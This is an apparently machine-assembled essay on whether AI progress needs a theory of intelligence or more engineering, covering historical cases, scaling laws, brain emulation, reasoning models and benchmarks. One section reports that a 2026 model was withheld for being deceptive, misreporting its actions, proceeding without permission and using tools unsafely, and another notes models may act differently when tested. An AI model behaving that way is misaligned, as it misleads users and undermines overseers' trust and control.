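For a boiler at 100 °C and a condenser at 30 °C, Carnot's limit on efficiency is 1 − 303 ÷ 373, or 19 per cent. Newcomen's engines were less than 1 per cent efficient. Before Carnot, nobody could have known whether a perfect engine would reach 19 per cent or 90, or that hotter steam would raise the limit.

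The Wright brothers, who flew in December 1903, couldn't explain lift either, but they could calculate it. They used a formula that was already in circulation:

lift in pounds = k × (speed in miles an hour)² × (wing area in square feet) × C

C depends on the shape and angle of the wing, and k is the same for all wings. Their 1901 glider lifted far less than the formula predicted, so they built a small wind tunnel and measured C for many shapes. They also concluded that the usual value of k, 0.005, was much too high. (That value carried Smeaton's name, because it went back to his work on windmills.) They settled on about 0.0033. For the 1903 machine, with 510 square feet of wing, an airspeed of 30 miles an hour and a C of about 0.5, this gives

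0.0033 × 30² × 510 × 0.5 ≈ 757 pounds

The machine and its pilot weighed about 750 pounds. With the old value of k, the brothers would have expected 1,150 pounds of lift and might have built a machine too heavy to take off.

According to McDaniel's *1903 Wright Propellers*, the Wright brothers ran more wind-tunnel experiments before designing the propellers and concluded that a propeller is a wing that moves in a circle. That let them reuse what they had learned about wings. Mathematicians were working out the lift of an idealised, infinitely long wing in the same decade, but designers had no usable theory of real wings until Ludwig Prandtl's group in Göttingen produced one during the First World War.

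The Wright brothers built an airplane without a theory of why it worked, but they knew which quantities mattered and measured the ones they couldn't calculate.

### Forty-eight wooden propellers

Propellers were still difficult in 1916, when William Durand and Everett Lesley of Stanford University began to test them for the American government. Nobody could reliably calculate the best shape for a new aeroplane. Durand and Lesley described a propeller by five features: its pitch (how far it would advance in one turn if it cut through air as a screw cuts through wood), how the pitch changed along the blade, and the blade's width, outline and cross-section. They chose three values for the first and two for each of the others, and made a model of every combination:

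3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 models

Durand and Lesley ran each model propeller in a wind tunnel at different speeds and recorded its thrust and the power it absorbed. A designer could then look up the shape that suited a particular engine and aeroplane. Their *Experimental Research on Air Propellers, II* extended the work to 16 more shapes, a model with adjustable pitch, and propellers mounted one behind another.

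This is parameter variation, which means improving a device by systematically changing its settings and measuring the results, without a theory of why the results change. Engineers used it widely, but historians paid it little attention until Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer, made these tests a case study, according to *the durand lesley propeller collection* (2015). Vincenti argued that the method is valuable because it lets engineers design devices without an adequate theory.

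It did need some theory. The models were only three feet across, and Durand and Lesley had to know what they implied about a full-sized propeller. The answer came from the physics of similar shapes. If V is the speed of flight, n the number of turns a second and D the diameter, then propellers of the same shape should be about equally efficient whenever V ÷ (n × D) is the same. A nine-foot propeller that turns 25 times a second on an aeroplane flying at 176 feet a second (120 miles an hour) gives

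176 ÷ (25 × 9) = 0.78

A three-foot model turning at the same rate gives 0.78 in a wind of only 40 miles an hour. In *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight*, Durand and Lesley (1926) compared such results with measurements from real flights to see how far they carried over. They also compared their models with calculations that treated each slice of the blade as a small wing. Pilots had been flying behind propellers for two decades by then, but in *Comparison of model propeller tests with airfoil theory*, Durand and Lesley still called the corrections those calculations needed "far from satisfactory".

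The method can only improve the kinds of device that engineers have already thought of varying. Durand and Lesley could have carved ten thousand propellers without inventing the jet engine. They also began with propellers that worked fairly well, so they could measure whether each change helped. To build human-level AI this way, people must already have a kind of machine that can be improved until it reaches human level, and Deutsch denies that they have one.

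### Two ways to count discoveries

Anyone can find examples to support either side. Radio and the atomic bomb, for instance, both came after the physics that predicted them. In the 1960s, two American agencies tried to settle a similar question by counting.

The Department of Defense ran the first of these studies, Project Hindsight. Its teams compared 20 weapon systems and other pieces of military equipment with their predecessors and traced the improvements to about 700 research "events". They classed 91 per cent of the events as technology and 9 per cent as science. Nearly all of the science was applied. Only two events, or 0.3 per cent of the total, came from basic research not directed towards a use.

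The National Science Foundation, which funded a lot of undirected research, answered with its own study. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) covers five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, the video tape recorder, magnetic ferrites (materials used in computer memories) and matrix isolation (a way of studying unstable molecules by trapping them in frozen gas). About 70 per cent of the events behind these innovations were "non-mission" research, done for the sake of knowledge. 20 per cent were research with a practical mission, and 10 per cent were development.

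Hindsight looked back only about 20 years, while some of the TRACES events dated from the 1850s. That matters because undirected research tends to come early. In TRACES, 70 per cent of it was more than 20 years old when the innovation appeared, against 38 per cent of the mission research. We can estimate what a 20-year limit would have done to the TRACES result. Of every 100 events, it would leave

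70 × 0.30 = 21 non-mission events

20 × 0.62 ≈ 12 mission events

and all 10 development events, if those were recent. The non-mission share would drop from 70 per cent to 21 out of 43, or just under half.

So the choice of window explains much of the disagreement, but not the whole gap between 70 per cent and 0.3 per cent. Hindsight's teams compared each weapon with its predecessor, so they also left out any science that both had used. They gave every event the same weight, so the invention of the transistor counted no more than a minor improvement to a component. Each agency ended up with a result that justified its own budget, so both results call for some caution.

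The same choices would decide the result for AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. Someone who traced its origins back 20 years would find faster chips, bigger collections of text and a lot of clever engineering. They would miss the 1986 paper on backpropagation by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, two of whom worked in a psychology department or had trained in psychology. But undirected research isn't a theory of the finished device. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams had a way to train networks, but they didn't know what very large ones would be able to do.

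### Alchemy

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, said at the main annual conference on neural networks that machine learning had become alchemy. He and Benjamin Recht were accepting a prize for a paper they had written ten years earlier. One of his examples was a model that stopped learning because somebody had changed how the software rounded numbers. Alchemists had helped to develop metallurgy, dyes and glassmaking, he said, but they also believed they could turn lead into gold. He thought alchemy was fine for a photo-sharing service but not for systems that make decisions about health care.

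Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, called Ali Rahimi's complaint insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he wrote that in the history of technology "the engineering artifacts have almost always preceded the theoretical understanding". He listed the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane, radio and the computer, and compared the complaint to criticising James Watt for not being Carnot. More recently, he argued, researchers had abandoned neural networks for over ten years, even though the networks worked well in practice, partly because they preferred methods they could prove theorems about.

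LeCun's historical examples are weaker evidence than they look. He is careful to say that radio came before information theory, but it came after Maxwell's theory of electromagnetic waves, without which nobody would have known to look for them. The computer is an odder choice, since in 1936 Turing described a machine that could run any program, before anyone had built an electronic one. In each example, some theory came before the device and some came after. LeCun's story about neural networks is better evidence, because it shows that insisting on theory can hold back progress.

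Rahimi hadn't asked engineers to stop until the theorists caught up. *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), which he wrote with Recht, explains that they used "alchemy" to mean a method that gets practical results, not as an insult. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi added that the problem was really teaching rather than theory. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems so that newcomers could learn why a trick works instead of copying it. Neither Rahimi nor LeCun believed that the theory has to come before the machine, but they disagreed about how serious a problem it is to work without one.

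### Four hundred language models

Deep learning's version of the propeller tests is the scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data and its computing power. The best known comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted this formula to the results:

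L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| L | The loss, or average error in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). For each token, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the one that actually came next |
| N | The number of parameters, the adjustable values in the model |
| D | The number of tokens in the training text |
| E | The loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because people's next words are partly unpredictable |
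| A, α | Two fitted numbers that determine how much loss comes from the model being too small |
| B, β | Two fitted numbers that determine how much comes from having too little text |

A loss of 0.69 would mean that the model typically gave the right token a probability of 50 per cent. A loss of 2 corresponds to about 14 per cent, which is quite good when there are tens of thousands of tokens to choose from.

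Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that the company's existing model, Gopher, was too big for the amount of text it had been trained on. They trained a replacement, Chinchilla, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so the two runs used about the same computing power. The table shows the formula's results for both models, using corrected fitted values (E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43, β = 0.3658).

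| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| E | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| A/N^α | 0.0503 | 0.0815 |
| B/D^β | 0.1321 | 0.0752 |
| Predicted loss (L) | 1.9996 | 1.9739 |

Chinchilla loses a little from being smaller than Gopher and gains more from its extra text. It did perform better on a large range of tests, and it was cheaper to run. Developers could use cheap training runs to plan an expensive one, much as aeroplane designers had used three-foot model propellers to plan full-size ones.

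The numbers needed correcting because the original fit was faulty. Without access to DeepMind's data, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results from the colours and positions of dots on a published chart. The original formula didn't fit these results. It also implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should have about 70 tokens for each parameter, although DeepMind had used 20. DeepMind's team had given a range of uncertainty so narrow that it would have taken about 600,000 training runs to justify, but they had done fewer than 500. They later confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding the published numbers had made the fit worse. The corrected formula gives about 20 tokens for each parameter.

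The error didn't affect Chinchilla, because DeepMind had also estimated the best ratio in two other ways, and those estimates were right. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms the practical advice. As with the Wrights' k, a widely used number was wrong for years until somebody went back to the measurements.

When the formula is fitted to small training runs, its predictions for larger ones get worse as the gap in computing power grows, according to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026). *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns that these "laws" aren't necessarily universal, and that even the shape of the formula may partly come from how people fit it. The returns also diminish quickly. Halving the part of the loss that comes from limited text takes nearly seven times as much text (2^(1/0.3658)).

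A bigger limitation is that L measures only how well a model predicts text. By the corrected formula, the typical probability of the right token rose from 13.5 per cent for Gopher to 13.9 per cent for Chinchilla. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, Chinchilla got 67.5 per cent right, over 7 points more than Gopher. Predicting the second improvement from the first would have required testing other models on MMLU. Nor can anyone tell from L whether a model will write a correct program or tell the truth about what it has done. The formula also covers only the first stage of training, which developers now follow with a great deal of training by reward. Human level doesn't appear in the formula, so nobody can use it to work out the value of L at which a model would reach that level.

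### An explanation, six years late

For years nobody could explain why the exponents have the values they do. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) have probably come closest, in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, for the case where the amount of training text is the only limit. They calculate the exponent from two measurements of the language.

The first is how quickly the connection between two tokens weakens as they get further apart. If a story mentions a dog, "barked" becomes more likely in the next few words but hardly more likely 200 words later. At a distance of n tokens, the strength of the connection is roughly n^(−c). The second is how much an ideal reader's uncertainty about the next token falls as the reader sees more of the preceding text. After n tokens, the uncertainty that more context could still remove is roughly n^(−u). (Cagnetta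 and colleagues call these exponents β and γ, but β already has another meaning in the formula above.)

The argument then takes three steps.

1. A model has to notice a connection before it can use it. In a text of D tokens, accidental patterns have a strength of about D^(−1/2), so weaker connections are lost in the noise.
2. The longest distance at which a real connection stands out is therefore the n for which n^(−c) = D^(−1/2), which is n = D^(1/(2c)). More text lets the model make use of words further back.
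3. If the model quickly learns to use everything within that distance, what remains is the uncertainty at that distance. Putting this n into n^(−u) gives D^(−u/(2c)).

The predicted exponent is u/(2c). For TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by a language model, they measured u = 0.325 and c = 0.88:

0.325 ÷ (2 × 0.88) = 0.185

With ten times as much text, the model should be able to use words nearly four times as far back, and the loss above its minimum should fall by about 35 per cent. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the prediction was 0.141. Cagnetta and colleagues then trained small models from scratch, and the curves matched both predictions well, with no numbers adjusted to improve the fit.

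The result is impressive, but the models were small and used only a few tens of tokens of context, whereas commercial ones can take in more than 100,000. The third step also rests on an assumption about how fast networks learn, which the experiments support but don't explain. Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Frontiers*, offer a rival account, deriving scaling laws from the idea that models learn common patterns before rare ones. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found similar curves in models trained on random walks through a network of points, where the data had no such regularities. This suggests that the statistics of language can't be the whole reason for scaling laws, though it doesn't refute Cagnetta and colleagues' calculation for language.

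OpenAI researchers published the first well-known scaling laws for language models in 2020, and companies spent billions of dollars relying on them before anyone could derive any of the exponents from theory. The companies were following Sutton's advice in "The Bitter Lesson" to use general methods and more computing power. AI does resemble steam in that the machine came before the theory. Like Carnot's theory, the theory developed so far explains one aspect of the machine's performance but does not explain most of its behaviour.

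### Copying a brain

Another way to avoid needing a theory of intelligence is to copy something intelligent. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford published a roadmap for whole brain emulation. The plan was to preserve a brain, cut it into very thin slices, scan them, use software to trace every cell and connection, and run the resulting model on a computer. They argued that the project was formidable but had a well-defined goal, whereas AI researchers had no clear way to measure how far they were from success. The engineers would have to understand how a nerve cell works, but not how billions of them produce a thought.

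How much computing this takes depends on how much detail matters. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated 10^18 operations a second if simple models of nerve cells are enough, 10^22 if the program has to follow the electrical behaviour of each cell's branches, and 10^25 if it also has to follow the chemistry. Supercomputers passed the first of these in 2022. Scanning is much further behind. In 2024 a team at Harvard and Google published a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, which took up 1.4 petabytes (1.4 × 10^15 bytes). A whole brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so at the same resolution it would need

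1.4 × 10^15 × 1.2 × 10^6 ≈ 1.7 × 10^21 bytes

or more than a million times as much storage.

Nobody has yet published a simulation that does everything the worm *C. elegans* does, though it has only 302 nerve cells and should be easy by comparison. John White, Sydney Brenner and two colleagues published the wiring of those cells in 1986, after more than a decade of tracing them by hand through photographs of slices. The map shows which cells connect, but not how strong each connection is or, in many cases, whether it excites the next cell or quietens it. Guessing the strengths is hopeless because, even with only ten possible values for each of 7,000 connections, there would be 10^7000 combinations.

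In 2023 Andrew Leifer's group at Princeton published a more direct test. They stimulated the worm's nerve cells one at a time with light and watched how the others responded. The responses often differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because the cells also release chemicals that reach cells they aren't wired to. Images of the wiring don't show these chemical signals, so the copy lacked them.

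Recent work has gone better where researchers had more information than a map alone. In 2024 a team in Beijing simulated 136 of the worm's nerve cells in a virtual body, after adjusting the connections to match recordings from living worms, and the body wriggled towards food. In the same year Philip Shiu and colleagues built a simple simulation from a new map of a fruit fly's brain, which has well over 100,000 nerve cells. They treated all the cells as nearly identical and used estimates of which ones excite their neighbours. The simulation correctly predicted many of the cells involved in tasting sugar and extending the mouthparts to eat. So a crude theory of nerve cells and a good map can account for some reflexes. Neither project came close to reproducing an animal's whole behaviour, including what it learns during its life.

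Size isn't the main obstacle to simulating a brain. In November 2025 the Allen Institute in Seattle and its Japanese partners announced a simulation of nearly ten million mouse nerve cells with 26 billion connections. But they based it on general data about cells and regions, so it wasn't a copy of any particular mouse's brain, and nobody expected it to behave like a mouse.

Emulation would therefore replace a theory of intelligence with a theory of nerve cells, which would be easier to test. Researchers would have to understand nerve cells well enough to decide which details to leave out. They may not discover that they left out too much until a copy built from an apparently complete wiring diagram fails to behave like the original, as happened with the worm.

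### What testing can't replace

People who build without a theory have to find out what their machine does by running it. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a language model it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in an interview carried in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* that it was also more deceptive and more prone to push ahead with tasks without asking permission. It didn't always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done, and it sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe.

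Jain described a trade-off. OpenAI wanted the model to be less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, and GPT-6.1 Astra had improved at this. But a model that persists through obstacles may also persist when it doesn't have permission. That is a plausible explanation for one of the faults, though OpenAI didn't claim to have established it. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the company cancelled the release first and planned to investigate the cause of the regression afterwards.

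By the test of surprises, this was a failure of theory. OpenAI's engineers had trained the model much as they intended, and it was more capable, as they had hoped. But it was also less honest. They couldn't have predicted that from any scaling law, and they couldn't yet explain it.

The delay lasted only seven weeks. On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it says scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). Someone who thinks theory is unnecessary could fairly point out that testing caught the fault and more engineering produced a model the company was willing to sell. But a model can improve on a test without its makers learning why the last one failed, so we can't tell from the quick release whether OpenAI found the cause.

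Many useful things have become reasonably safe this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for seventy years before anyone knew how it worked. Steam boilers killed thousands of people in the nineteenth century, and engineers made them safer partly by filling them with cold water at well above their working pressure to see whether they leaked. That test is convincing because a boiler that holds at 150 pounds per square inch will also hold at 100, at least until it corrodes.

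Nobody knows of a similar rule for language models. A model that reports its actions honestly in 10,000 difficult test cases may not do so in the next easy one. Researchers can't say what makes one case harder than another for honesty, or which untested cases the results cover. Models can also pick up clues that they are being tested, and may act differently when they do. Neither Cagnetta and colleagues' theory nor a complete account of how prediction produces general ability would help with this. Similarly, a boiler inspector can't use thermodynamics to predict whether a rivet is about to fail, and needs to know about the strength of iron instead. AI developers need a theory that connects how they train a model to what it will do in situations they haven't tried. OpenAI had to cancel a finished product because it lacked such a theory.

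## Do the gaps in today's systems call for new ideas or for more engineering?

OpenAI's engineers couldn't predict how GPT-6.1 Astra would behave, but they made it more capable than its predecessor. People disagree about how far this kind of progress can go. Some think more computing power, more data and better training will bring today's systems to human level. Others think these systems lack an idea that no amount of spending can replace, though they mean very different things by "an idea".

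### What a survey can't tell you

Marcus Thomas (2025) argues in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I* that progress towards AGI is "theory-limited rather than data- or scale-limited". He builds on Deutsch, and by AGI he means a system that can keep creating and improving explanations without limit. His main argument against today's methods comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who showed that a record of what happened is not, in general, enough to work out what would happen if somebody intervened.

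An example with two variables shows why. Suppose a survey of 100 people asks whether they exercise and whether they sleep well.

| | Sleep well | Sleep badly |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise | 40 | 10 |
| Don't exercise | 10 | 40 |

If a doctor persuaded someone to start exercising, that person's chance of sleeping well would depend on why exercise and good sleep go together.

Exercise improves sleep: 40 ÷ 50 = 80 per cent

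Good sleep gives people the energy to exercise: 50 ÷ 100 = 50 per cent

An easy job leaves people time for both: 50 ÷ 100 = 50 per cent

In the second and third cases the exercise has no effect on sleep, so the patient has the same chance as anyone else. All three explanations can produce exactly this table, so no method using only the table can determine whether the answer is 80 or 50, even if the survey covered a million people.

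The proof is sound, but it applies to people too. We overcome the limit by experimenting, or by assuming something about how the world works. Much of the text that language models learn from describes experiments, and a report that a coin toss decided who exercised would rule out the second and third explanations. Developers also train models on tasks in which they run programs and see the results. So Thomas's argument counts against machines that only observe, which the leading developers no longer build.

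He also argues that training can't take a model beyond a fixed range of hypotheses. Training changes the values in the network, but the network's design determines which functions those values can express, much as a pocket calculator can only do the sums its circuits allow. This is true by definition, but the range is enormous, and a model that can write and run its own programs can get around some of its limits. To show that the limit matters, one would need an example of something outside the range that people can work out.

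### A return to research

Ilya Sutskever was one of three researchers who won the 2012 image-recognition contest, and he later became OpenAI's chief scientist. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), Sutskever called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies could invest at low risk because bigger models trained on more text were reliably better. He didn't believe another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, and he expected a return to research. The Decoder (2025) reports that he later clarified that scaling would continue to bring improvements, but "something important" would still be missing.

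Sutskever thinks the missing piece is a better way to learn. He says models generalise much worse than people, meaning that what they learn in one situation helps them less in another. He told Patel that he has ideas about the principle behind human learning but can't discuss them, because companies no longer share such ideas freely. His company had raised $3 billion to pursue them, so he has a financial interest in the view that ideas matter more than size, while the companies that have spent far more on data centres have the opposite interest.

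Yann LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company with a different design in mind. In September 2026 he told the French magazine Alliancy that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. In talks over the past few years he has compared text with sight. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second:

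16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10^6 bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10^14 bytes

That is about as much as all the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. LeCun wants machines to learn from video and other sensor data to predict the consequences of actions, in terms of objects and events rather than individual pixels. The comparison shows how much data a language model misses, but it doesn't show that the model needs that data, since people who have been blind from birth become as intelligent as anyone else.

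LeCun agrees with Thomas that bigger language models won't be enough, and he calls for a new kind of machine. But he has argued that machines usually come before the theory that explains them, so he doesn't agree that people must work out a theory of intelligence first.

For a report published in March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked researchers how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, and 76 per cent answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67 per cent worked mainly in universities and 19 per cent in corporate research (AAAI, 2025). About a fifth of all respondents were students. Respondents chose to take part, so they may not be typical of the field.

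The wording is also ambiguous. A respondent could think that scaling won't be enough but that ordinary engineering will supply the rest. And "current approaches" could include or exclude training models to reason, which was only months old when people answered. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists the abilities that the report's panel found lacking: long-term planning, continuous learning, memory for particular events, and an understanding of cause and effect. The list doesn't settle what it would take to add them.

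### "We know how to build AGI"

In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that OpenAI was confident "we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it", but he didn't explain how. He also thought AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and noticeably change what companies produce.

The laboratories have since become more specific about dates. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that, if the trend held, AI systems could in 2027 do tasks that take a person weeks. In September OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It said it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

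These plans don't require today's methods to contain every idea that human-level AI needs. If engineering alone can produce a machine that does good research, that machine could look for any missing ideas. The dispute would then matter less, although the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues suggests that AI agents in mid-2026 were better at running research than at judging it.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that some leaders of AI laboratories expect AGI within one to four years, while the median answer in a large survey of researchers was 2047. Different definitions of AGI explain part of the gap, but even people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data reach very different conclusions.

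### The test scores

Few people on either side said beforehand what result would change their minds, but their arguments imply predictions. If today's systems can't deal with anything new, they should have kept failing tests of that ability however much companies spent. If they lack nothing important, their scores should have kept rising, and their usefulness at work should have roughly matched those scores.

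The ARC Prize Foundation designs tests that are easy for people and hard for machines. In ARC-AGI-2, a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule, and the player has to apply it to another grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI.

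| Test | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (May 2025) | 95.0% (September 2026, OpenAI's figure) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (best model at its March 2026 release) | 62.7% (September 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026, on a corrected set of problems) |

GPT-6 Astra achieved all the later scores. The two FrontierMath scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected the problems between the two tests and reduced their number from 50 to 43. But that change is too small to explain the rise from 5 to 97 per cent, so language models had not reached their limit in 2025.

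ARC-AGI-3 is also relevant to Thomas's argument, because a player who presses a key to see what happens is intervening. A system that does well at these games can therefore learn at least some of the effects of its own actions. His theorem is still true, but Astra isn't the kind of passive learner it describes.

The scores are weaker evidence for the engineers' view than they seem, because OpenAI hasn't published how it trained Astra. Outsiders can't tell whether the gains came from further work on existing methods or from new ideas the company kept secret. Sutskever's claim about a hundredfold increase in scale is hard to test for the same reason.

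A high score may also be weak evidence of other abilities. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that AI developers optimise their systems directly for the measures they use to judge progress, which lets performance improve without much scientific understanding. Sutskever suspects that companies invent practice tasks with the published tests in mind, and that this partly explains why models score so well yet have had so little economic effect. He described asking a model to fix a bug. It introduced a second bug, and when he complained about that one, it brought back the first.

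One result is easier to classify as a matter of engineering. On the day it reported the score of 62.7 per cent, the ARC Prize Foundation also ran Astra with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing context, the material a model has in view as it works. A long game produces more context than the model can keep, so the system has to select what to save. With these features, the same model scored 99.9 per cent. The Foundation treats the lower score as the fair one for comparing companies, and it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. But better software around the model raised the score by about 37 points without any new theory of intelligence.

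In *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) suggests judging progress by how much people still have to specify. He argues that large models cover many subjects, but people still choose the data, rewards and prompts, so the human "has been moved, not removed". He says a leading model now needs far more people than a narrow system did ten years ago. That is a fair warning, but a leading model also does the work of thousands of narrow systems, so the labour per ability may well have fallen.

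### Was step-by-step reasoning a new idea?

Much of the improvement since 2024 came after developers began to train models to reason at length before they answer. Whether the recent record supports the theorists or the engineers depends largely on whether that change counts as a new idea or as more engineering.

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google gave a language model worked solutions as examples, so that it would write out its own steps. Its score on a set of school arithmetic problems rose from 18 to 57 per cent. In September 2024 OpenAI went further and previewed o1, a model it had trained to produce useful steps. OpenAI didn't publish the details, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and explained its method.

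The core of DeepSeek's method is simple. The model attempts a problem many times, and a program checks the final answers. Suppose that 4 of 16 attempts are right, and that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average reward is 0.25, so each attempt does better or worse than average by

right: 1 − 0.25 = +0.75

wrong: 0 − 0.25 = −0.25

Training then makes every step of the right attempts a little more likely and every step of the wrong ones a little less likely. Over many problems, habits such as checking one's work become more common because they tend to occur in successful attempts. In DeepSeek's first experiment, the model's score on a difficult school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent, although nobody had shown it how to reason.

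Most of the method was old. Ronald Williams published the basic rule for this sort of training by reward in 1992. But if all 16 attempts at a problem are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. So the method needed a model that could already solve some hard problems by luck, and developers got such models by scaling.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models was worth about as much as ten times the computing power in the first stage of training, though the models cost more to run. They also give the growth in computing power for notable models as 4.1 times a year. At that rate, a factor of ten takes

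log 10 ÷ log 4.1 ≈ 1.6 years

On some tasks, reasoning saved much more than about twenty months. On the original ARC-AGI puzzles, four years of growth from GPT-3 to GPT-4o raised the score from 0 to 5 per cent. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 per cent at the end of 2024. Spending more on the earlier method would probably not have solved those puzzles within any reasonable time.

So training models to reason was a new idea, in the sense that developers needed it and didn't know beforehand that it would work. That counts against anyone who thought in 2023 that bigger models would be enough. But it wasn't a theory of intelligence, and researchers, not philosophers, found it by trying things on large models. Another company could match the result four months after the first preview. Altman's confidence is reasonable if the remaining gaps need ideas of this size, but not if they need something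 like Deutsch's account of creativity.

### Dividing the credit

Researchers have also tried to measure how much progress came from ideas and how much from scale. The usual measure of an idea is how many times less computing power a model needs to perform equally well. By an earlier estimate, better methods made language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, while the computing power itself grew about ten million times. Because these factors multiply, the natural way to compare them is by their logarithms, 4.3 and 7, which gives ideas

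4.3 ÷ (4.3 + 7) = 38 per cent

of the total. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which ideas those were. They took a small modern model and removed the innovations of recent years one by one. Most had saved less than a factor of two, and together they came nowhere near 22,000.

The missing factor turned out to depend on scale. Before 2017 most language models were LSTMs, networks that read text one token at a time and keep a running summary of it. A transformer, which Google researchers introduced that year, processes each token with direct access to all the earlier ones. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the transformer's advantage grew with computing power. They extrapolated the trend to the scale of 2023 and got this breakdown.

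| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share (by logarithm) |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 times | 72% |
| Chinchilla's balance between model size and text | 3.7 times | 16% |
| The other innovations they counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Together | About 3,360 times | 100% |

This leaves a factor of about 6.5 unexplained. One idea accounts for most of the measured gain, unlike in chess, where Grace found mostly small steps. But the idea produced such a large gain only because companies then spent enormous sums on it. Epoch AI reads the same experiments as showing an advantage of 6.3 times at 10^15 operations and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. So the idea's share of the credit depends on how much computing power one assumes.

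*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains how forecasts depend on the way methods and computing power combine. Economists usually multiply the quality of the methods by the computing power, so a tenfold improvement in either makes the result ten times better. At the opposite extreme is a model in which the smaller of the two limits the result, so better methods add nothing until there is enough computing power to use them. The truth is probably somewhere in between, but the closer it is to the second model, the less a brilliant theory would achieve by itself.

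It also complicates Sutskever's case for small research companies. He pointed out that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 graphics cards. An idea can start small, but if its advantage appears mainly at large scale, researchers with small computers may overlook it or think a worse idea is better. Patel objected that people adopted the transformer only as they saw it work with more and more computing power, and Sutskever agreed.

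The breakdown depends on a bold extrapolation, because the largest model Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters and they projected the trend several orders of magnitude further. They also ran no experiments on data, which Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* is the main source of what people call algorithmic progress.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published by Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2026, reported a test of that view. Patel and a co-author combined published model designs from different years with public text collections from different years, and trained small models on each combination. Between 2019 and 2025, better data cut the computing power needed by a factor of 12.0, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it by a factor of only about 15, less than the 44 expected from multiplying the two. Much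 of the data work was extracting, filtering and selecting web pages, which almost anyone would call engineering. Patel and his co-author warn that careful selection may matter less for large models, and that the main benefit of newer designs was to make large training runs possible.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, looked at finished models instead. They used 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 tests to put the models' capability C and the tests' difficulty D on one scale:

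score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

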